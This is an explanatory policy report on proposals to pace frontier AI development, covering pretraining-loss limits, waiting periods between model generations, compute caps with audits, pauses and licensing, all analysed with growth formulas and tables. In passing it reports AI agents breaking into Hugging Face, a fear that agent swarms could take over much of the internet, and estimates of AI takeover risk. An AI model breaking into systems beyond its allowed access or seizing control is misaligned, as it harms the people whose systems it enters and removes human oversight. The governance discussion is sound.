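- a ceiling on risk, judged by outside assessors, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month

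They thought the government could impose some form of pacing at once, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI goes wrong. On this view, extra time became more valuable as models improved. Amodei changed his mind because AI had been drastically speeding up AI research since about that summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent the time on safety.

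He did not say how much companies should slow down. Two proposals in November were more specific. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested shared limits based on a measure called pretraining loss, and Amodei suggested a compulsory waiting period.

### Limits on pretraining loss

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its loss is low if it gives high probabilities to the fragments that really come next. If the model gave the i-th fragment a probability pᵢ, its loss over N fragments is

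loss = −(1/N)·Σ ln pᵢ

This is the log-perplexity in OpenAI's published figures. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely fragments.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so loss could serve as a common measure across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage, where Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

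A loss limit has an advantage over a compute threshold because it still applies if better algorithms reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute. But models can approach the limit quickly. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876. Getting from there to 0.70 would take eight years at the rate OpenAI's losses fell until early 2026, but under 14 months at the rate since then. OpenAI's newest models already have losses between those two values.

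On 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but named three weaknesses in this one. Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, with capability scored on Anthropic's benchmark index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
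| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

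The third weakness is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan considers this the riskier route to capability, and that Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments per word, which makes each fragment easier to predict. A simple shared limit would stop Anthropic before OpenAI. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to dislike the measure, but Kaplan's first objection still holds, because the gap between loss and capability also appears in OpenAI's models. The comparison problem looks solvable. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily build a shared test set, and measuring loss per character would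 remove the effect of fragment length.

Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit as one measure among several. They worry more about an overhang, a stock of improvements that companies discover but are not allowed to use. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, models could jump most of the way back to the original trend. They also think further training may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into automated researchers, which a loss limit would not prevent.

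### A longer generation interval

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for US law, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Lifland quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). A company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially.

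Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. In a commitment quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the company says it will wait 14 days before using each frontier-advancing model for research on the capabilities of later models. It can use the model for other work in the meantime.

A wait acts like a longer generation interval in an epidemic. When R = e^(r·Tg), the growth rate r equals ln R/Tg. If every infected person still infects R others but takes w days longer to do so, growth slows by a factor of Tg/(Tg + w). Suppose in the same way that each generation of models takes τ days to produce the next, and that a rule adds w days without changing how much better the next one is. The new pace, as a share of the old, is

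τ/(τ + w)

Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen a 120-day cycle to 134 days, slowing progress by about 10%. If automation shortened the cycle to 14 days, the same wait would halve the pace. However fast the research became, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. In the feedback model of automated research, growth runs away because each cycle is shorter than the last, but a fixed wait sets a minimum cycle length.

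Postponing the rule still reduces its total benefit, which is w days for each generation still to come. Each generation that arrives before the rule takes effect takes w days off that total. Introducing a 60-day wait one month late loses about 15 days with 120-day cycles and more than four months with 14-day cycles. A waiting rule doesn't decay as a compute threshold does, but a delay of the same length loses more time as research speeds up.

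Häggström finds Anthropic's offer hopelessly small. He optimistically assumes that after self-improvement takes off, it would take six more generations of Claude for AI to reach a decisive level. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks, while six of 60 days would come to about a year.

### When older models keep working

Even those totals are too high, because the formula assumes that research stops during the wait, when in practice it continues with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposals through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the one being held back.

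Lifland used the same group's model and looked at two earlier milestones. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The agreement between the two analyses is weak confirmation, since both depend on one model.

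A simple equation shows how much it matters that research continues. Suppose software S would double every D days without a wait, and that the speed of research is proportional to the quality of the best model that researchers may use. A wait means they use the model from w days ago:

dS/dt = k·S(t − w)

where k = ln 2/D. If S grows at a steady rate g, then

g = k·e^(−g·w)

The table compares the two assumptions, treating each doubling of software as one generation:

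| Days per generation | Wait | Pace if research stops | Pace if older models keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 14 days | 90% | 93% |
| 120 | 60 days | 67% | 77% |
| 30 | 14 days | 68% | 78% |
| 30 | 60 days | 33% | 50% |
| 14 | 14 days | 50% | 64% |
| 14 | 60 days | 19% | 35% |

A waiting period between model generations becomes somewhat less effective, but it still slows research more when generations are shorter. Its real effect is probably smaller at present, because human researchers and larger training runs also contribute to progress, and the wait does not slow them.

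Cycles also overlap, because a company can prepare its next training run while its latest model waits, and small upgrades may arrive every few weeks. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. The nine-month rule that Lifland and colleagues proposed in August would close this loophole, because it depends on a model's age, not the size of the improvement.

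In late November, Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Lifland's modelling suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is small because researchers keep finding better methods during the six weeks and can use them when the run begins.

### Rivals who do not wait

Anthropic's waiting period does not bind other companies. Amodei hopes that competitors will copy such practices, partly because job candidates favour companies that have them. He calls this a race to the top, and concedes that it works best for the leading company, although leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy draws competitors into a race for superintelligence as well as for safety. A company that waits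 alone may be overtaken, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government help.

A law could bind every American company but not Chinese ones. If a leading American company can do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one, as Parrack estimates, then by the cycle formula it could wait for up to 0.9 times the length of its cycle and still keep up. That is 108 days when a cycle takes 120 days, but less than 13 days when it takes 14. If older models keep working during the wait, the company could wait about twice as long. A 90-day wait could therefore be short enough for the US today and too long once research is highly automated. A fixed wait is effective against fast self-improvement because it is long relative to a short cycle, but for the same reason it can make a country that waits alone fall behind, so its length may have to change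 unless rivals join.

This calculation leaves out some benefits of going slower. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. It would also give American companies more time to protect their models and methods from theft. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American algorithms, so slower progress in the US would slow China too.

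Lifland nevertheless thinks Amodei relies too little on international agreement. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the US lead over China is far shorter than that.

### Moving chips away from research

Another approach is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a plan published for the AI Futures Project. As a first step, each company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them. In the plan's invented example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, including safety.

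A cap on compute for capabilities research would lead companies to move chips from that research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway AI self-improvement, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to agree on something more durable.

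Their estimate assumes a January 2027 start, but a rough calculation indicates what would be lost by starting later. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research computing power by a factor of 4.3. In the model that Tadepalli used to analyse Anthropic's acceleration, this would slow software progress to about 52% of its former pace if research labour stayed the same. But the plan's cap also covers the chips that run AI researchers, and if labour fell as much as computing power, the pace would drop to 23%.

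Each month of delay loses more time under a stronger cap. If the cap halves the pace of all later progress, starting three months late loses three months of the gain, as with a wait that halves the pace. A cap that cuts the pace to a quarter gains a year if about four months of uncapped progress remain when it begins, and starting it three months late loses nine of those twelve months.

A percentage cap also permits more research as companies buy chips. If a company's total computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, then after about 18 months 15% of its chips will provide as much computing power as 64% did at the start. The cap would still slow the company, but a government that wanted to hold research at a fixed level would have to keep lowering the percentage.

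elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, weigh the cap against waiting periods. They favour combining them if politics allows, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait helps more in the long run. On the first day of a waiting rule, researchers have the same models as the day before, and the rule costs them nothing until a new model would have become available. A cap takes chips away from their experiments at once.

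*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) questions whether the chips for safety research should come from capabilities research. It models a company that divides its chips between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving chips from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. The regulator in the model accepts only a limited loss of service to customers and a limited delay to each new capability, so the model does not show what a much longer slowdown would achieve. The results suggest that safety research loses value if it comes late, even when the pace of AI stays the same.

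### Checking where the chips go

How well a cap works depends on how capabilities research is defined. The plan counts any work that makes models more capable, including experiments, data preparation and training, even if the work also improves safety. Larsen and Dean concede that many cases are borderline. A company could label a capabilities project as safety research, or rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of its logs. It could also serve customers and then train on their conversations, so the plan counts that use separately.

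The plan's website, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), describes ways to make cheating harder. Companies would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research, and would report through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method would not stop a determined company from cheating, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported using 15%, the cap, might be using 21%, which is 40% more than allowed.

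Waiting periods need similar checks. Lifland points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that a company could secretly use its new model for research on chips that nobody monitors. The logs and audits take time to set up, which is a reason to begin them before anyone agrees on a cap or a wait. Anthropic has made a start in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it gives a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power and promises to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

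### Disagreement about what pacing means

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares pacing to flattening the curve in an epidemic, but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. He distinguishes input limits, such as compute caps, from speed limits on progress and from safety gates that companies must pass before going further. He thinks that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that companies could game them fairly easily. He would use all three in sequence.

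Leicht expects politicians to want slower AI progress soon, perhaps after another incident. If nobody has worked out a good method by then, he thinks they will choose a blunt one, such as shutting down a company or banning new models. He also notes that passing a bill can take longer than a model generation, so a law written for one generation may take effect during the next. This would be less of a problem for a rule that lets an agency lengthen the wait, as Amodei proposes.

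Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. A leading company could gain from a limit that stopped competitors from catching up, or from audits that small companies could not afford. Amodei's proposals partly counter the charge. A wait that applies only to frontier-advancing models falls mainly on the leaders and lets others close the gap. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with regulation should not protect companies from lawsuits. But Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself while suggesting 60 to 90 days for the law. The shorter wait is a small burden at today's pace, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept the longer one, which would also bind its competitors.

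## Pauses: whether they can come too early as well as too late

A pause goes further than a wait or a cap because it temporarily stops all frontier development. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The institute wanted companies and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

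No leading company announced a pause in response. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, so a six-month pause might have changed little for it. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

Some people who now want to slow AI down think the letter came too early. Amodei compares safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Tom Davidson, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved roughly nothing useful. Both are thinking of what researchers could have learned from the models. The letter also called for auditors and regulators, and governments could have started setting those up while models were weak, though they would have known less about the dangers.

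### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate the best time to launch superintelligence if the aim is to maximise the remaining life expectancy of people now alive. An earlier launch carries a higher risk of killing everyone, but the longer the launch is delayed, the more people die first of old age and of diseases that superintelligence might have cured.

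The model has three ingredients:

- m₀, the yearly death rate before the launch, is 1/40, because the average person has about 40 years left.
- m₁, the death rate after a successful launch, is 1/1,400, about the rate for healthy 20-year-olds today.
- P(t) = p₀·e^(−λt) is the probability that a launch at time t kills everyone. It starts at p₀ and falls as safety work advances. If safety work removes a share g of the remaining risk each year, λ = −ln(1 − g).

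Average remaining life expectancy is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)·(1 − P(t))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch, the chance that it goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

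The initial risk does not appear here, so it affects only how long the wait is. If the risk is already below this level, the best choice is to launch at once. Bostrom's formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at the best launch date | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
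| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the risk starts high and safety work makes slow but real progress. They are shorter when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. At these death rates, about 0.2% of people die each month, so waiting another month is worthwhile roughly as long as it lowers the launch risk by more than 0.2 percentage points.

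### Four phases of safety progress

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety work will not advance at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch in two. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he leaves loosely defined, is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that moment and the launch. In Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems, so he expects moderate progress. Phase 2 has four parts:

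- 2a, lasting weeks to months, brings very rapid progress, because researchers can test the real system and use its abilities in their work.
- 2b, lasting about a year, brings fast progress.
- 2c, lasting several years, returns to about the pace of Phase 1, as the easier problems run out.
- 2d continues indefinitely, with very slow progress.

Bostrom modeled eight scenarios, with AGI arriving after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years. Over a wide range of initial risk levels, the best pause in Phase 2 lasted from a few months to a few years.

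An invented example shows why. Suppose the launch risk is 20% when AGI arrives, halves during the three months of 2a, halves again during the year of 2b, and then falls by 10% a year in 2c. In 2b the risk drops by about 0.4 percentage points a month, which is worth waiting for. In 2c it starts at 5% and drops by only 0.04 points a month, so the best pause ends with 2b, after 15 months. A 15-month pause before AGI, when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, would cut the risk only from 20% to 17.5%.

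When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose the length of Phase 1, the best plan is often to hurry through it to reach the productive months sooner, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

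### Whose lives the model counts

The short waits depend heavily on what the model tries to maximise. The table starts from a launch risk of 20% and changes the aim, using the simpler model without phases:

| Aim | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Longest lives for people now alive, with 1,400 years after success | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| The same, with 60 years after success | 11 years | 4 years |
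| Best chance that humanity survives, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 29 years | 7 years |

In the last row, deaths from old age no longer count against waiting, because humanity continues without the people who die. The 0.1% is an assumption, but any small figure gives a long wait. Bostrom says that he considers only existing people, and cites his 2003 paper, which found that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make human extinction less likely.

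His other adjustments matter less. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the wait, or shortens it if life after the launch would be much better than life now. Reluctance to gamble with one's life lengthens the wait somewhat. Giving priority to the worst-off shortens it, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose. With a 20% risk that halves each year, the best wait is eight months for someone with ten years left to live and just over three years for someone with 60.

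In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to the omission of future generations and to letting a calculation of life-years override people's preferences. He argues that most people would refuse a large risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, whereas Bostrom does not discuss consent. He also points out that Bostrom's assumptions can favour launching at once despite a 95% risk of killing everyone, though only if safety work achieves almost nothing. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any policy, but Häggström sees this disclaimer as a way to avoid responsibility for it.

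Häggström's objections undermine the claim that the pause should be short. They do less to undermine the claim that it should come late, because that claim depends on when safety researchers learn fastest. Someone who cares about future generations would also want to use phases 2a and 2b, and would then keep waiting.

### How overhang builds up

During a pause, an overhang can build up in chips as well as in methods. Suppose a government bans large training runs for a year and restricts nothing else. Factories keep delivering chips, so at the present growth rate companies end the year with 2.6 times as much computing power. Researchers keep running small experiments, and if methods improve sixfold, each chip achieves six times as much. When the ban ends, a company can begin a training run with about 16 times the effective computing power of its last one. Without the ban, it would have taken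 several smaller steps and had time to test each model.

*We're not ready* calls this a partial pause and raises the concern that a campaign for a full pause might lead to a partial one instead. Such a ban leaves companies free to expand their hardware, find better algorithms and improve models they have already trained. It could also end early if companies found a way to scale up that the ban did not cover.

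The size of the jump depends on how much progress continues. If chips and methods advance at a share φ of their usual pace during a pause of p months, then

jump afterwards = φ·p months of progress

lasting delay = (1 − φ)·p months

If φ is two thirds, a 12-month pause delays AI by four months and is followed by a jump of eight months' progress. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* says powerful AI would then arrive later, with a shorter "crunch time", the critical period just before it arrives.

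φ is probably below 1 even under a narrow ban, because some methods need large runs to test them and because researchers would have to work without newer models. A ban on all research into AI capabilities would lower φ further, though chips would still pile up. Regulators could also limit the first training runs after a pause and raise the limit in steps, provided they still had the power to do so. Bostrom's extreme case is a pause that lasts until consumer hardware can run dangerous models, when no government could control them.

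Other critics fear that AI would not recover from a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably cause a long slump. This conflicts with the fear of overhang, because if investors leave, companies stop buying chips, and there is much less computing power to drive a sudden jump when the pause ends.

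Bostrom lists both dangers. He suggests that a pause could unintentionally become permanent, because whoever is in charge at each new launch date may again prefer to wait. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers an extremely long stop unlikely, since people will not forget a technology with such large benefits. She thinks stopping too little is by far the greater danger. Competition between countries also makes a permanent stop less likely, unless a single authority controls AI everywhere.

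### Why a pause is not like a short lockdown

Waiting can make a short lockdown more effective, because infections in the meantime reduce the number of people who can still catch the disease. AI development has no equivalent effect, since letting models become more dangerous before a pause does not reduce the danger that remains afterwards.

The rebound after an AI pause also differs from the rebound after a lockdown. A lockdown that comes too early at least postpones the epidemic, but if chips and methods advance at full speed during a pause, AI catches up to where it would have been without the pause, and little or no delay remains.

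In AI, the closest things to immunity are repaired software and institutions that know how to respond to accidents. People can work toward both during a pause, using existing models. Whether a pause achieves anything therefore depends on how far safety research, security and government advance before it ends.

An early pause can still be worse than a late one if people can accomplish less during it. Davidson would choose an international pause in two years over one now, because he thinks a pause could be about ten times as useful once AI can help solve the problems. He calls this very tentative. He also expects a slowdown to help more than a complete stop with the same total delay, because researchers could deal with problems as they appeared in new models.

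If only one pause is possible, and a later one would be ten times as useful, waiting is better as long as the chance of still being able to pause later is above 10%. People who want to pause now doubt that a later pause will be possible, or think that an early pause would help to make it possible.

### The case for pausing now

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. He would have the US resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless. He would then want the US to go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down too.

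One deal he would accept was proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. Like the system of control Barnett has in mind, it would limit training, monitor chips and restrict research. Many of these controls do not yet exist, and a pause could give governments time to build them.

In November, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argued instead that companies should stop improving algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying they should stop "right now". In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), where he spoke as a private citizen, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at around 10%, and the chance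 of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slows down.

Whether a later pause is possible depends on security. Christiano thinks that if a company builds a very powerful model and then holds it back, there is a good chance that someone will steal the model or the methods behind it, and the company could then no longer gain time by waiting. He also doubts that companies would notice soon enough that something was going wrong. Bostrom's late pause requires stopping at the right moment, and automated research could make that moment very short. If progress runs away, as it can in the feedback model, starting the pause a few weeks late means pausing with a very different system.

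The earlier example can show how an early pause affects a later one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that companies or governments will manage the 15-month pause after AGI, which cuts the risk from 20% to 5%. The overall risk is then 15.5%. Adding a 15-month pause now changes it as follows:

| Effect of pausing now | Chance of the later pause | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pause now | 30% | 15.5% |
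| Leaves the later chance unchanged | 30% | 13.6% |
| Makes the later pause more likely | 50% | 11.0% |
| Makes the later pause less likely | 10% | 16.2% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the early pause's effect on the later pause is larger than its direct benefit. Lifland and Christiano would use an early pause mainly for negotiation and security, which could make a later one easier. Davidson accepts that pausing now might make a later pause easier, but he also fears it could make one harder if people see that nothing useful came of the first.

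### The case against pausing now

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland disagrees with him mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. A pause of a year or two is not worthwhile if companies can manage the danger as they build AI, but even that is too short if the problem takes many years to solve.

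Researchers also disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI research will start accelerating itself within three years on a fixed stock of chips, and thinks it is too early to pause. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Even someone who accepts Erdil's lower estimate might want to prepare for a pause.

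Leicht argues that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, he thinks present conditions are unusually good because there is little unused computing power, several companies compete, and democracies control the chip supply chain. The reply objects that he treats a pause as a random draw from all the ways AI might develop. The people who design a pause can influence how it ends, for example by keeping export controls in place. But unused computing power would grow during any pause that let chips accumulate.

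Bostrom's list of ways a pause could fail includes two that involve lost credibility. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. If people call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows, the public may stop believing the warnings. The 2023 letter is a partial test of the second. Companies ignored it and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later many employees of frontier AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. The earlier warning evidently did not stop people from raising the subject again, although it may have lost some support.

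Most of the other failures on the list could happen at any date:

- Development moves abroad, into secret projects or into the military, where there may be less oversight.
- Countries cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
- Badly designed rules add paperwork without reducing the danger.
- A recession makes people more hostile to one another, or the campaign for a pause turns some supporters violent.
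- AI companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers.
- The world spends longer exposed to threats that better AI could have reduced.
- Enforcement creates a powerful system of control that governments could abuse.

On a conference panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause. Max Hodak, a neurotechnology entrepreneur, replied that banning AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). This objection gets stronger the longer a pause is delayed, because inspectors have to watch smaller clusters as training methods improve.

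### Pausing alone

Bostrom thinks a pause would cause the fewest of these failures if the leading company used some of its lead to work on safety. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but carries a greater risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. An international ban can last the longest and is the hardest to end.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that if the leading companies stopped alone, the companies behind them would catch up and take greater risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks this kind of criticism overlooks better plans. A company could limit its losses by moving its capabilities researchers to safety and products during the pause, and resuming capabilities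 research if the pause did not persuade others to join. But Irving concedes that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, which companies are not used to doing.

Competitors would soon catch up with a company that paused alone. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The 15-month pause in the example would outlast either lead.

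Parrack, of Forethought, argues that these few months understate how much the US could slow down. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it would endanger national security. He thinks the real American advantage is a lead of several years in computing power. If China used half of its computing power for AI research, the US could match that with about 6% of its own and still have 17 times as much as China for everything else. It could also do twice as much research as China and use the rest for safety, security and running AI systems.

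Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong: China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls might fail, or the US might lose its lead by accident. The first is a serious possibility because, at his ratio of 3.5 to one between leading American and Chinese companies, four Chinese companies together would have slightly more computing power than one American company. The US government could respond by pooling American chips, but that would take time and probably new legal powers.

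His argument is also about slowing research, and it supports a complete stop less well. Suppose the US leads by nine months and stops for 15 while China continues at full speed. The US is then six months behind. If its larger stock of chips makes its research 1.9 times as fast, it catches up in about seven months. But 1.9 assumes that both countries have equally good models. Once AI does most of the research, China's better models could cancel the American advantage in chips, and the gap might grow. Lifland's plan allows for this by making the pause conditional on the talks. If Amodei's estimate of the lead is right, negotiators would have about 6 to 12 months before Chinese models caught up, or less if the US wanted to keep part of its lead.

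## Licensing: slow to build, and easier to pass after an incident

Unlike a pause, which stops every frontier developer at once, a licensing law works model by model. A developer may not release a model, or under a stricter law may not train it, until an agency approves. Many governments already license medicines and nuclear reactors this way. Proposals to license frontier AI reached the US Congress in 2023 but did not become law. They have much more support now, but a licensing system takes years to build, so part of the period in which it could help will pass before it is ready.

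### What happens while officials decide

When a model needs a licence, it stays off the market until officials finish reviewing it, so a slow review delays the developer. If officials only have the power to stop a dangerous model already in use, the public stays exposed to it until they act.

A licence that covers only release still lets a company use an unreleased model in its own research, where AI might speed up its own development. Requiring a licence for training would address this, but officials would have to rely on forecasts because there would be no finished model to test.

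Before licensing can work, legislators have to pass a statute and create or expand an agency. The agency has to hire people who understand frontier models, develop tests, decide what counts as passing, and catch companies that evade the rules. METR needed eleven weeks to assess one risk, automated research, at one company.

The tests may be the slowest part of a licensing system to build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a draft federal bill, points out that nobody yet has the evaluation methods, the measures of self-improvement and loss of control, or the certified assessors that the bill relies on. It says these will probably take several years to build.

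### From proposal to enforcement

The EU's AI Act shows how long a broad law can take, although it does not license general-purpose models. The Centre for Future Generations notes that it took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. Its duties then began in stages:

| Law | Proposed | Passed | Duties begin | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 52 months, or 64 to the first possible fines |
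| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | 2024 | December 2027 at the earliest | 80 months |
| California, SB 53 | February 2024, as SB 1047 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 23 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. The duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. The EU postponed them largely because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

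The state laws came faster because they mainly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. Even so, Ziosi and colleagues say California is still working out how to implement SB 53 a year after passing it.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and brought them into force only four months later. Companies now have to pass a security review before offering a chatbot to the public. But the regulator already existed and did not need a legislature's vote. Its review also deals mostly with what chatbots say, while an American agency would have to test for abilities that are much harder to measure.

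### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI systems above some level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent body. Congress enacted neither proposal. Critics said that licensing would protect the leading companies from smaller competitors, and Altman's support made that objection more plausible.

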